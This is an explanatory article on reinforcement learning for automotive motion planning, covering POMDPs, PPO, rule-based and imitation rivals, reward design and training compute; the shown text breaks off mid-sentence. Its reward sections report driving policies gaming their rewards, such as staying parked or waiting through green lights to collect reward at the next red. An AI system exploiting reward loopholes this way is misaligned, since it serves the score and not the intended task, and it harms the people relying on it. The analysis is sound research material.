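# Is reinforcement learning an appropriate tool for automotive motion planning?

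## The planning task and the doubt about reinforcement learning

Motion planning is the part of automated driving that chooses a vehicle's path and speed over the next few seconds, such as when to start a lane change, how hard to brake for a cyclist, and whether to take a gap in traffic or wait for the next one. Engineers have traditionally built motion planners from hand-written rules and numerical optimisation. Over the past decade, researchers have also tried deep reinforcement learning. A neural network drives, almost always in a simulator, and receives a number called the reward after each step. Training shifts the network towards behaviour that collects more reward over time.

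*Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Szilárd Aradi, 2020) reviewed the early research in this field and concluded that too many problems were open and that it was "hard to predict whether reinforcement learning is an appropriate tool for automotive applications". Judging that doubt requires knowing what the planner has to do, how the training works, and what other methods could do the job.

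### Four layers of decisions

Aradi splits driving into four layers. The top layer, route planning, picks the roads from start to destination. Shortest-path algorithms such as Dijkstra's and A* handle this well. Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, consider route planning developed and commercialised, and Aradi found no reinforcement learning papers on it.

The behavioural layer decides what the car should do on its current road, such as follow, overtake, yield or change lane. Engineers usually write it as a state machine, a set of named manoeuvres with conditions for switching between them. Much of the reinforcement learning research addresses this layer, because a small set of actions suits the algorithms.

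Below that, the trajectory layer turns "change left" into a sequence of positions, headings and speeds that a real car can follow. Few papers in the survey addressed this layer alone. In most of those, the network placed the points of a spline, a smooth curve for the car to track. The control layer then converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. Many early papers addressed this layer, focusing on lane keeping and car following.

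A motion planner spans the behavioural and trajectory layers, but some learned planners also handle the control layer by outputting steering and acceleration directly.

### A motorway merge as a formal problem

Reinforcement learning requires the task to be stated in a fixed mathematical form. For driving tasks, such as joining a busy motorway from a slip road, this is usually the partially observable Markov decision process, a tuple $(S, A, T, R, \Omega, O)$.

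- $S$ is the set of states. A state holds everything relevant about the scene: the position and speed of every vehicle, the shape of the road, and how willing each driver is to open a gap.
- $A$ is the set of actions, for instance accelerate, brake, hold speed, move left.
- $T$ is the transition function. It gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. In a simulator, $T$ consists of the vehicle physics plus the code that drives the other cars.
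- $R$ is the reward function, which might pay for a completed merge and charge heavily for a collision.
- $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations. The most minimal version in Aradi's survey has four numbers: the distance and relative speed of the two cars on either side of the target gap.
- $O$ is the observation function, a model of the sensors. It gives the probability of each observation in each true state, so it covers radar noise and the car hidden behind a lorry.

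"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. "Partially observable" means that the planner works from $\Omega$ and never has $S$. This matters a great deal in a merge, because no sensor can detect whether the driver behind the gap will brake. To deal with this, one merging system in the survey gave its network a memory of recent traffic, which could contain signs of what the other drivers would do.

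The policy, written $\pi$, is the function that maps observations to actions. Here it is a neural network. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten decisions a second, a crash ten seconds away still counts for about 37% of its full penalty. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it counts for practically nothing, so the penalty does not train the policy to brake early.

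A policy with a high return can be hard to find. Aradi describes a 2019 merging experiment by Bouton and colleagues with a mix of cooperative and uncooperative drivers on the motorway. A policy trained directly in dense traffic learned to stay put in the merge lane, so it never crashed but also never merged. The researchers solved this by starting training in light traffic and gradually raising the density.

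### How the policy learns

Value-based methods learn $Q(s,a)$, the return the car can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. Given good $Q$ values, the car only has to pick the action with the largest one. Training relies on a consistency condition called the Bellman equation. For example, the value of braking now should equal the reward for this step plus $\gamma$ times the best $Q$ value in the next state. The algorithm drives, compares the two sides and adjusts its estimates to reduce the difference. Early versions stored $Q$ in a table, which quickly becomes very large. In one example from Aradi, a two-car overtaking problem on a straight track took 12,960 entries, even with coarse bins. The deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table with a neural network. It still has to compare a finite list of actions, but steering and acceleration are continuous,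 so most authors divided each into three to nine levels. Using few levels makes the car's motion jerky, while using many multiplies the combinations and slows learning.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The network outputs a probability for each action, or a mean and spread for a continuous quantity such as steering angle, and the car drives by sampling from these. The algorithm then estimates the advantage of each action, which is how much better the outcome was than the average expected from that state. It changes the network's weights to make actions with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely. Many versions train a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected return for this comparison. Policy-gradient methods handle continuous steering easily, but the plain version uses data inefficiently. Its advantage estimates hold only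 for the policy that gathered the data, so it uses each batch once and then has to drive again.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found a simple way to get several updates out of one batch. Their algorithm, PPO, limits how much the policy gains by moving away from the version that collected the data. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and $\hat{A}_t$ the estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average over the batch of

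$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

with $\epsilon$ typically around 0.2. Suppose the old policy moved into the gap with probability 0.30 and this went well. Raising that probability improves the objective up to 0.36, where the gain stops. If it went badly, lowering the probability pays off only down to 0.24. The minimum covers one more case. When an update has accidentally made a bad action likelier, the clipping doesn't apply and the full penalty stays in place.

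PPO's performance depends mostly on the clip. Schulman and colleagues compared variants on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the same objective without any limit averaged −0.39, worse than random. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that PPO has since become one of the most popular algorithms that learn from their own fresh driving data. Most current reinforcement-learned driving policies are trained with it.

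### The rival methods

The oldest competitor is the rule-based planner, in which engineers write the candidate manoeuvres and scoring rules by hand. Many of these planners build on the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following formula from 2000 that makes a car accelerate towards a target speed and ease off as the gap to the car ahead shrinks. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) extends it into a simple planner called PDM-Closed. The planner finds the centreline of the lane along the route and assumes that everyone else keeps their present speed and direction. It then generates 15 candidate trajectories by combining five target speeds (20% to 100% of the speed limit) with three lateral positions (on the centreline and one metre to either side). It simulates each for four seconds, scores them on traffic rules,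 progress and comfort, and picks the best. If even the best would hit something within two seconds, it brakes hard.

Anyone can trace why such a planner did what it did, but it can only do what someone wrote down. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* that PDM-Closed cannot change lanes. A hybrid built on it still won a major planning competition in 2023.

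Trajectory optimisation replaces the short list of candidates with a search over all feasible motions. In the formulation that Hu and colleagues give, the planner solves

$$\min_{u}\ \Big[ J_N(x_N) + \sum_{k<N} J_k(x_k,u_k) \Big] \quad \text{subject to}\quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\ \ x_k \in \Omega_{\text{free}}$$

where $x_k$ is the vehicle's state at step $k$, $N$ the last step, $u_k$ the control input, $J$ the cost, $f$ the vehicle dynamics and $\Omega_{\text{free}}$ the space free of collisions. Limits on speed, steering and so on enter as further constraints. Model predictive control is the version that solves this over a short horizon and re-solves it at every planning step as the scene changes. The constraints are explicit, which makes the method attractive for safety. But somebody has to choose $J$, and Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*,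 say that hand-crafting a cost that yields human-like driving takes tremendous engineering effort. The method also generally needs a forecast of where everyone else will go, which is awkward when the other drivers' movements depend on the car's own.

Imitation learning avoids the cost function. It trains a network on recorded human driving to make the human's action the most probable output in each recorded situation. Car makers and their suppliers can collect these recordings in bulk, and Hu and colleagues report that the basic version, behaviour cloning, is already common in commercial use.

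The weakness of imitation learning is that small errors compound. The network learns only from situations that a competent human got into. If it drifts half a metre towards the kerb, it is in a situation the human never recorded, so its next action is probably worse and the drift grows. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the worst case. If the network errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on the expert's situations, the expected number of extra mistakes over $T$ steps can reach $T^2\epsilon$, since one mistake can spoil every step that follows. At ten decisions a second, 15 seconds of driving is 150 steps. An error rate of one in a thousand would give 0.15 expected mistakes if each stayed isolated, but the worst-case bound is 22.5. In a simulation by Dauner and colleagues, a learned planner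 starts out in the same lane as the human driver, extrapolates its own errors and leaves the road.

Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learned policy drives, an expert supplies the correct action for each situation the policy reaches, and the network retrains on the enlarged dataset. If the expert can recover quickly from the policy's mistakes, the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. However, DAgger requires an expert to be available during training.

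More recent theory is less favourable to imitation. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that with continuous actions, such as steering, the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the physical system is stable and the expert's behaviour is smooth. Their proof uses specially constructed systems, so it does not predict how fast a car's errors will grow. The bound also does not apply when the policy commits to several actions at a time, when it uses a richer kind of randomness, or when the expert data cover a wide enough spread of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops two of these exceptions into practical remedies.

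The same result applies to any method that learns only from the expert's recordings, including "offline" reinforcement learning, which adds rewards to a fixed dataset and never drives. Interaction, rather than the reward, protects a policy from compounding errors, because a policy that drives during training experiences the consequences of its own drift and can learn to steer back. This is the best argument for using reinforcement learning on cars. But the policy makes mistakes as it learns, so in practice it has to train in a simulator, and it learns the simulator's errors too.

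### Aradi's assessment in 2020

Aradi credited deep reinforcement learning with two main advantages. It can take in unstructured data such as raw or lightly processed camera and radar input, and the trained network needs relatively little computation to run. Both are true, but they are properties of neural networks in general. A network of the same size trained by imitation accepts the same input and runs just as fast. The survey puts much less emphasis on an agent's ability to learn from its own mistakes.

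But there were also five obstacles. The first was unrealistic modelling of the environment and sensors. Most studies gave the policy exact positions or idealised sensors, only a few added noise, and highway studies almost always kept the road layout fixed. The second was the computation needed for training. An agent could learn lane keeping in a few hundred episodes, but one that drove in highway traffic took 300,000, and every change to the reward or the network meant starting again. Third, it was doubtful that policies trained on perfect observations and simplified vehicle physics would transfer to real applications. Fourth, robustness was largely unknown because researchers usually validated an agent in the same environment that had trained it. The fifth was industrial validation, since standards such as ISO 26262, which covers the functional safety of vehicle electronics, barely addressed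 deep learning. Some researchers added a separate layer to check each planned trajectory before the car executed it, but Aradi thought this could not guarantee full coverage in complex scenes.

The survey also remarks that the hardest scenarios, such as urban traffic, were missing from the literature, which is a slight overstatement. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, had already trained a policy on simulated town streets with cars and pedestrians, although they let it ignore traffic lights and speed limits. But the survey was broadly right, since the field in early 2020 consisted mostly of small sub-tasks in simplified simulators. Aradi suggested combining deep reinforcement learning with classical control, and left the main question open.

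### What "appropriate" could mean

The question has no single answer, because reinforcement learning can be used in a vehicle in quite different ways. *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts the wider robotics literature by the role that learning plays, and three of those roles matter most for cars.

The most ambitious option is to make the learned policy the sole planner, with its output going straight to the controller. Shen and colleagues describe such policies as fast and compact, but with limited generalisation, interpretability and safety guarantees. All five of Aradi's obstacles apply fully here.

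Reinforcement learning can also be one component among several. A learned policy might choose the manoeuvre while a conventional planner works out the trajectory and acts as a safeguard. Hu and colleagues find this arrangement typical of field implementations. Reinforcement learning can also support a conventional controller. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), for example, uses it to improve a model predictive controller. These designs can tolerate occasional errors by the policy if the other parts catch them, so much of what has to be proven concerns those parts instead of the policy.

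Reinforcement learning can also be a training step after imitation. The network first learns to copy human drivers and then practises with a reward. *MAGNIFIED* (2026) fine-tunes multimodal large language models, which process images as well as text, in this way to plan motion. The car ends up with an ordinary neural planner, and reinforcement learning is used only during training. It therefore has to meet a lower standard, which is that the extra step improves the planner's driving without making anything else worse.

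### The test environments

Evidence on all three comes mainly from a handful of shared test environments. Some tests are closed-loop, meaning that the planner's actions change what happens next, and others are open-loop, meaning that they don't. Open-loop scores can mislead badly. *NAVSIM* (2024) recounts that a network that used no camera input matched the state of the art on one popular open-loop dataset.

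- **CARLA**, from Dosovitskiy and colleagues, is an open-source closed-loop simulator of artist-built towns that renders camera images.
- **nuPlan**, from Karnchanachari and colleagues, turns 1,282 hours of human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore into short simulations, usually closed-loop, with exact object positions and maps. Its **val14** split, from Dauner and colleagues, holds 1,118 scenarios of 14 types.
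- **Waymax**, from Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023), in *Waymax*, replays or re-simulates nine-second snippets of real traffic on graphics processors at high speed, without simulating sensors.
- **InterPlan**, from Hallgarten and colleagues, consists of 80 nuPlan scenarios altered to include rare or highly interactive situations, such as accident sites, jaywalkers and forced lane changes.
- **NAVSIM** gives the planner real camera and lidar recordings, takes a single four-second plan, and scores it in a simulation where nobody reacts.
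- **HUGSIM**, described in *HUGSIM* (2024), rebuilds real streets from recorded images as photorealistic 3D scenes and runs them closed-loop; *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) uses it to test planners trained only on NAVSIM data.

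## Reward functions and the driving they produce

A reinforcement-learned planner has no written rule for when to brake or yield. Its priorities come from the reward, so a mistake in the reward can become a mistake in the driving. Most driving rewards are a weighted sum, roughly

$$r_t = w_p\,\Delta d_t - w_c\,C_t - w_l\,|e_t| - w_j\,|j_t| - w_v\,V_t$$

Here $\Delta d_t$ is the distance covered along the route in one step, and $C_t$ is 1 if the car collides and 0 otherwise. The lane term uses $e_t$, the distance from the lane centre. The comfort term uses $j_t$, the jerk, or rate of change of acceleration, which passengers feel as a jolt. $V_t$ counts broken traffic rules, such as crossing a stop line at a red light. The weights $w$ determine how many metres of progress it takes to offset a jolt, running a red light or a crash.

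Leaving out a term can be as harmful as weighting it badly. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner et al., 2025) discusses an earlier reward function that penalised collisions and leaving the road but did not reward progress. In traffic that reacts to the car, the best policy under that function is never to move. The policy trained with it still drove, partly because it also learned from human recordings and partly because the other cars replayed recorded paths and hit anything in their way.

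The designer also has to decide when to give rewards. As Aradi explains, a single reward at the end of the trip places few limits on how the policy can learn to drive, but learning is slow because hundreds of actions share that one reward. Rewards at every step speed up learning but pull the policy towards the designer's idea of good driving, which may not be the best one.

An episode, meaning one attempt at the task during training, ends when the car succeeds, runs out of time or does something unacceptable, usually colliding or leaving the road. Some designers end it earlier, for instance when the car gets too close to another vehicle, so that the policy gets negative feedback sooner. Ending an episode is itself a penalty if the car could still have earned rewards. But if most steps carry a penalty, the policy can learn to crash early to avoid the penalties for the remaining steps.

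### The parked car

Suppose a reward function gives 1 point per kilometre and subtracts 100 per collision. A parked car scores 0. A policy that crashes every 101 km gains 101 points between crashes and loses 100 at each crash, for a net score of +1. It therefore scores higher than the parked car, even though it is clearly too dangerous to use on a road.

In general, if the reward is $w$ per kilometre and the penalty for a crash is $c$, driving earns more reward on average than parking whenever the average distance between crashes exceeds $c/w$. Ending the episode at the crash doesn't change this threshold if the risk per kilometre is constant, because at the threshold the future driving that the car loses is worth zero on average.

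For driving to score higher than parking only when it is at least as safe as human driving, the crash penalty must equal the number of kilometres humans drive per crash. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner et al., 2025) cites about 829,000 km per police-reported crash in the United States, and a figure as low as 24,800 km for San Francisco. The penalty should therefore be between 24,800 and 829,000 points, depending on the benchmark, instead of 100.

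A crash penalty that is right for a fully trained policy can prevent a new one from learning to drive. A new policy may crash every hundred metres, each time earning a tenth of a point and then losing hundreds of thousands, so training would quickly teach it to stay parked.

### How published rewards did

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues tested reward functions from the research literature. They collected 19 papers, including an earlier one by Aradi, and studied ten closely. Only one of the ten included its full reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode. The researchers had to write to the other teams for the missing details.

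Nine of the ten reward functions were described in enough detail to compare a parked car with a car that drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of those nine gave the car that crashed a higher score.

The next test asked how much risk each reward would tolerate. Let $p$ be the share of trips that succeed, with the rest ending in a crash halfway. The break-even value of $p$ solves

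$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

where $G$ is the total reward for a trip. With +1 per kilometre, −100 per collision and a 10 km trip, success scores 10 and the crash scores 5 − 100 = −95. Break-even comes at 9.5 successful trips per crash, which is 100 km of driving, as before. Knox and colleagues compared these distances with human crash rates. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17, and the strictest would have accepted 2,000 times as many crashes as that. One of the nine came from a racing game, so it's unfair to hold it to road standards, but the other eight did no better.

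The most common fault was reward shaping, which means rewarding behaviour that the designer thinks will lead to good driving instead of rewarding the outcome. At least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded keeping to the lane centre, steering straight, overtaking or not changing lanes. Each of these is usually sensible, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from an erratic driver. One racing team admitted that its cars took poor lines through bends because the reward encouraged them to stay in the middle of the track.

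Shaping is misleading because it often seems to work. The policy learns faster, and the designer may not notice that the best policy under the new reward is worse than the best one under the old. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping is safe when the bonus has the form $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$, where $\Phi$ is any score for how promising a state is. Over a whole trip the discounted bonuses cancel, apart from the starting value and a final value that the designer sets to zero, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. But to use this result, the designer has to write down the true reward separately, and none of the eight closely studied papers with shaping did so.

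Knox and colleagues also propose checks for loopholes, missing outcomes and outcomes that the reward counts twice. They warn against tuning a reward by trial and error until the policy looks good. All eight teams that described their process had done this. Such a reward may suit only the algorithm, scenarios and training time used for the tuning.

### Policies that learn to stand still

A reward can pass most of these checks and still fail in training. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) used a reward that was about as simple as possible: +1 for reaching a point 50 metres past the merge and −1 for a collision, with a discount factor of 0.95. The best policy under this reward is clearly to merge, but agents that started in dense traffic, with gaps sometimes under two metres, stayed put.

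Suppose the discount factor is 0.95, the goal is 20 steps away, and a failed attempt crashes after 10. A reward of 1 for reaching the goal is then worth $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$ at the start, and a penalty of 1 for crashing is worth $-0.95^{10} \approx -0.60$. Trying to merge therefore beats standing still only if it succeeds more than about 63% of the time. An agent early in training succeeds far less often in dense traffic, so it learns to stop trying before it merges well enough to benefit from it.

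Bouton and colleagues started training in light traffic instead of adding a bonus for moving forward at each step, because more complex rewards tend to need a lot of tuning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2020) again found that standard methods failed. This time they changed the training traffic by adding increasingly sophisticated drivers in stages.

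Many other researchers did add bonuses, and some of their cars stood still for a different reason. Roach, a 2021 planner trained with PPO in the CARLA simulator, received a reward at every step for matching a target speed, position and heading computed by hand-written rules. At a red light the target speed is zero, so a stationary car receives the full reward with no risk of a crash. When Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach, some policies learned to wait through the green light to collect this reward again at the next red. Most stopped doing this with further training, but even a fully trained policy slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second as it approached a green light.

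### CaRL: paying only for route completion

Jaeger and colleagues replaced Roach's reward with a much simpler one, and called the resulting planner CaRL. At each step it receives

$$r_t = RC_t \cdot \prod_i p_{i,t} - T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completed in that step, so a whole route is worth 100 points. Each $p_{i,t}$ is a soft penalty that equals 1 while the car keeps to a rule and drops below 1 when it doesn't. If the factor for speeding were 0.5, a step that covers 0.05% of the route while the car is speeding would give 0.025 points instead of 0.05. Penalties that a policy can't avoid early in training, such as those for discomfort, have to stay above zero, or the policy would never receive any reward.

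Serious infractions end the episode, so the car cannot complete the rest of its route. $T$ is an additional penalty of 1 point for a collision or running a red light, and 0 otherwise.

This closes the traffic-light loophole, since a stationary car earns nothing and the total reward is finite. The reward also contains no hand-written driver for the policy to copy, but it gives the policy little guidance. PPO averages its updates over a mini-batch of driving steps. With the usual 256 steps, policies trained on Roach's reward scored 34 out of 100 on CARLA's driving score, and those trained on the simple reward scored 21. With 1,024 steps, the simple reward's score rose to 38, while Roach's fell to 2 because the policy got stuck not driving. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger batches remove some of the noise that would otherwise help a policy escape bad behavior. If so, some of the apparent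 need for reward shaping was actually a need for more data per update.

The simple reward needed one addition for nuPlan, where simulations always last 15 seconds, even if the car finishes its route early. Once the car had finished, the reward gave it no incentive to avoid a crash, so the researchers added a small bonus for every moment without a serious infraction.

A reward copied from nuPlan's own scoring formula, which adds up progress, safe distance, speed compliance and comfort, raised the nuPlan score by about 2.5 points. In preliminary CARLA tests, the same reward made the driving worse, because a car that stands still gets the full score on three of the four terms. In nuPlan, the car starts at the human driver's speed and replayed traffic may hit it if it stops, so the policy can't easily learn to stand still.

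CaRL's reward gives a car that crashes halfway along its route 50 − 1 = 49 points, far more than a parked car gets. CARLA's driving score has the same flaw, since it multiplies route completion by a factor for each infraction. Jaeger and colleagues kept the crash penalty $T$ small so that policies early in training would not learn to stay parked.

The discount factor also matters because it is CaRL's only incentive to drive quickly. CaRL trains at ten decisions a second with $\gamma = 0.99$, so waiting one second reduces the value of all later reward by almost 10%. On a 1 km training route at CaRL's average speed of 16 km/h, the discounted future reward is about 4.6 points. Leaving aside the soft penalties, a policy would gain by accepting a crash risk of up to 8% to save one second, a tradeoff that isn't apparent from the reward formula alone. The real threshold is probably lower, because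 the soft penalties include one for getting too close to a collision.

### Gigaflow: setting the weights after training

Gigaflow, the self-play simulator that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built, by contrast uses a long list of reward terms. The researchers draw new weights at random for each simulated road user in each episode instead of looking for the right ones. The table gives the main terms, with the values they later used for cautious driving.

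| Term | When it applies | Range in training | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 (fixed) | +1 |
| Collision | any collision, plus 0.1 per m/s of speed | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Off-road | leaving the road | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Red light | crossing the stop line | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Comfort | exceeding a limit on acceleration or jerk | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Lane centring | distance from the preferred line, per second | 0.00025 to 0.0075 | 0.00375 |

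The policy receives its reward weights as part of its input, and the simulator uses the same weights to calculate its reward. An agent with a red-light weight near zero loses little by running the light, while one with a weight of 1 loses as much as it gains from reaching a goal. Over many episodes, a single network learns a different way of driving for each setting. An engineer can then choose a driving style by changing the weights in the input, without retraining the network.

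The agents can't see one another's reward weights, so each has to cope with cautious, careless and occasionally wrong-way drivers without knowing which is which. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) also randomises reward weights in each episode. Its simulator penalises every traffic violation and can stop or remove the offender.

Gigaflow's discounting of future rewards could also make running a red light worthwhile, because a one-minute wait would shrink later rewards by about 18%. The researchers therefore capped red lights at ten seconds in training, which limits the loss to about 3%. They found that the policy still waited at much longer lights in tests.

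Researchers drew 200 random settings of the reward weights, ran each through nuPlan scenes and grouped the resulting paths to see which weights mattered. The preferred position within the lane explained the most variation, followed by how closely the car had to pass its goal. The collision weight was not among the top six.

Even at the cautious setting, a collision at 10 m/s loses the policy only 4 points, the equivalent of four goals. A policy that crashed once every five goals would still score higher than a parked car. Yet the trained policy, with cautious weights for every agent, averaged more than 3 million km between incidents in its own simulator. If the car can avoid a crash while giving up almost no reward, a small penalty is enough to make it do so. The size of the penalty matters when greater safety means giving up a lot of progress, for example when a car passes a row of parked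 vans that might hide a child. Driving slower is always a little safer there, and the size of the penalty relative to the reward for progress determines how much the car slows down. The parked-car test therefore can't predict a policy's crash rate, but it is better at showing which trades the policy would accept if it had to make them.

Jaeger and colleagues object that learning so many driving styles probably takes more data, and that someone still has to find good weights afterwards. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest tuning the weights until the policy matches an ideal human driver. The search would then take much less work, but the engineer would still have to decide what ideal driving is.

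### Can a safety engineer review a reward?

An engineer can evaluate a reward function to some extent by checking it for missing outcomes, calculating its parked-car threshold and working out how much delay would justify running a red light. Knox and colleagues suggest making this easier by expressing every term in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel were worth one dollar and earned one point, a death should subtract 11.6 million points. This would make the trade-off explicit, though few engineers would enjoy defending it in public.

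Some choices in designing a reward remain difficult. Any reward proportional to distance, including CaRL's, gives the same progress score to a taxi that always stops halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start, though most passengers would much prefer the second. The right choices also vary because good driving depends on the region, the weather and the type of road, as *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out.

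A larger problem is that the reward doesn't determine the driving by itself, so a reviewer who reads only the reward can miss faults. CaRL's reward allowed the car to choose its own lane, but early versions stuck to the suggested route because it was drawn on their input image, changing lanes at the suggested points even when this caused crashes. CaRL fixed this by removing the route from the image except at junctions, but the car then sometimes took the wrong turn.

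Rule-based planners don't escape the difficulty of choosing weights. A cost function is a reward with the sign reversed, and Knox and colleagues intend their checks for both. PDM-Closed scores its 15 candidate paths with a formula close to nuPlan's own:

$$\text{score} = \prod_m s_m \times \frac{5\,s_{\text{progress}} + 5\,s_{\text{distance}} + 4\,s_{\text{speed}} + 2\,s_{\text{comfort}}}{16}$$

The $s_m$ are multipliers for serious faults, such as causing a collision or leaving the road. nuPlan also has a multiplier for making too little progress, so a stuck car and a car that causes a crash can both score zero. Its designers chose to give obeying the speed limit twice as much weight as comfort. The score describes what matters on the road no better than many of the rewards that Knox and colleagues criticised.

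The rule-based planner is easier to inspect and correct once it is running. It scores each candidate path before it moves, so an engineer can look up why it chose one over another. Correcting a wrong weight affects the next decision. A learned policy uses its reward only in training, and the finished network contains no score to inspect. Gigaflow's adjustable weights narrow this gap, but they are still inputs to a neural network. Setting the red-light weight to 1 makes the car less willing to run a light, but engineers have to test the car to find out how much less.

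## Computation needed to train a policy and to run it

A learned policy should take little computation to run because it needs its reward only in training. This was the second advantage Aradi credited to deep reinforcement learning, and it assumes that learning moves the computation from the car to the training cluster.

### One decision in the car

PDM-Closed simulates each of its 15 candidate paths for four seconds in steps of a tenth of a second, which gives 600 vehicle positions per decision. It compares each position with the lane edges and with the predicted positions of nearby road users, so 50 road users in range require up to 30,000 overlap checks. Computation grows in proportion to the number of candidates, and harder traffic may need more of them. In results that Wu and colleagues collected, a rule-based planner called SPDM did best with 15 candidates on val14 and with 60 on InterPlan's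 rare situations.

The workload of a model predictive controller is harder to predict than that of a trained policy. The controller starts from a guess, simplifies the problem around that guess, solves the simplified version, and repeats from the improved solution until the solution barely changes. Planning may take a few rounds on an empty road and many more in a tight gap. Engineers can cap the number of rounds, but the car may then have to act on an unfinished plan.

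A policy network turns an observation into an action in one pass. The network that drives in Gigaflow has about three million weights, so a pass takes at least that many multiplications. It takes somewhat more because small parts of the network run once for every observed vehicle and map point.

This may not be less arithmetic than PDM-Closed needs. If an overlap check takes 50 operations, 30,000 checks take 1.5 million. But the network is better suited to graphics processors (GPUs), because its arithmetic is a short chain of matrix multiplications, while a simulated path has to advance step by step, with map lookups and conditions along the way. If the number of road users it observes has a fixed limit, the network also does the same amount of work on an empty street as at a crowded junction, which makes it easier to guarantee an answer before the next decision is due.

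Jaeger and colleagues found that CaRL was an order of magnitude faster than earlier planners on nuPlan. They compared whole programs, so part of the gap may come from differences in code efficiency.

A car needs each decision with little delay, and Gigaflow's speed figures are a poor guide to that delay. Eight Nvidia A100 GPUs make 7.4 million decisions a second, or roughly one per microsecond on each GPU, but they work in batches of 2.6 million decisions that each take about a third of a second. Planning can also require more than one pass through the policy. nuPlan requires a planned path instead of a single action, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran their policy for every vehicle in the scene for 0.3 seconds and submitted the path their own car took.

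A trained policy saves computation most clearly when planning further ahead. PDM-Closed plans four seconds ahead, which is 56 metres at 50 km/h, and planning 20 seconds ahead would take five times as much computation. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues placed an obstruction 156 metres in front of a car driven by the Gigaflow policy, the policy chose another route without search or extra computation. It had learned to do this in training, where episodes lasted up to six minutes.

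### How Gigaflow trains its policy

Gigaflow runs 38,400 simulated worlds at once on eight GPUs. Each world contains between 1 and 150 agents, for an average total of about 2.9 million. All agents use the same policy network, but each has its own destination, vehicle size and randomised reward weights.

1. For every agent, the simulator gathers the 20 nearest road users, 80 points along the surrounding lanes, 80 points on the nearest road edges, the traffic lights, the agent's own motion and its goal.
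2. The network gives a probability for each of 12 actions, which combine four levels of forward or backward jerk with three of sideways jerk. The simulator draws one action for each agent.
3. A simple vehicle model moves every agent forward by 0.3 seconds.
4. The simulator checks for collisions, red-light violations and vehicles off the road, and calculates each agent's reward.
5. After 128 such steps, about 38 seconds of driving, the training program uses the critic to estimate the advantage of each action. PPO then updates the policy in batches of 256,000 steps, going through the data three times.

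The usual figure of six million parameters for Gigaflow includes both the policy and the critic. The critic is a separate network with about three million parameters, and only the policy has to run in the car.

Controlling every agent with the same network saves a lot of computation. A single batched pass produces all the agents' actions, and nearly every agent's experience helps train the shared policy. If only one car in each world were learning, the simulator would still have to move all the others, but the simulation would produce far less training data.

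Gigaflow also reduces computation by dividing each map into a grid and checking an agent only against the road pieces in its own cell. It finds possible collisions in a similar way. The road pieces are four-sided and one metre long, and the eight base maps average 17 km of lane, or about 17,000 pieces each. Without the grid, comparing 2.9 million agents with every piece of their map would take around 50 billion checks per step.

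Memory is another constraint, because the agents' observations contain over 100 million items at every step. Gigaflow stores only the state of each world and rebuilds most observations when PPO uses them. During training, it also randomly leaves out 40% of the road-edge points and half of the lane points. This lets the system fit on GPUs with 40 GB of memory, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues expect it to also make the policy less sensitive to missing sensor data.

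### Discarding uneventful driving

Most driving is uneventful, even in a simulator full of reckless agents. A car on a clear, straight road gets about the return the critic predicted, so the estimated advantage of its action is close to zero. Such steps barely change the policy, but their updates take as much computation as those for any other step.

Gigaflow therefore discards step $t$ if

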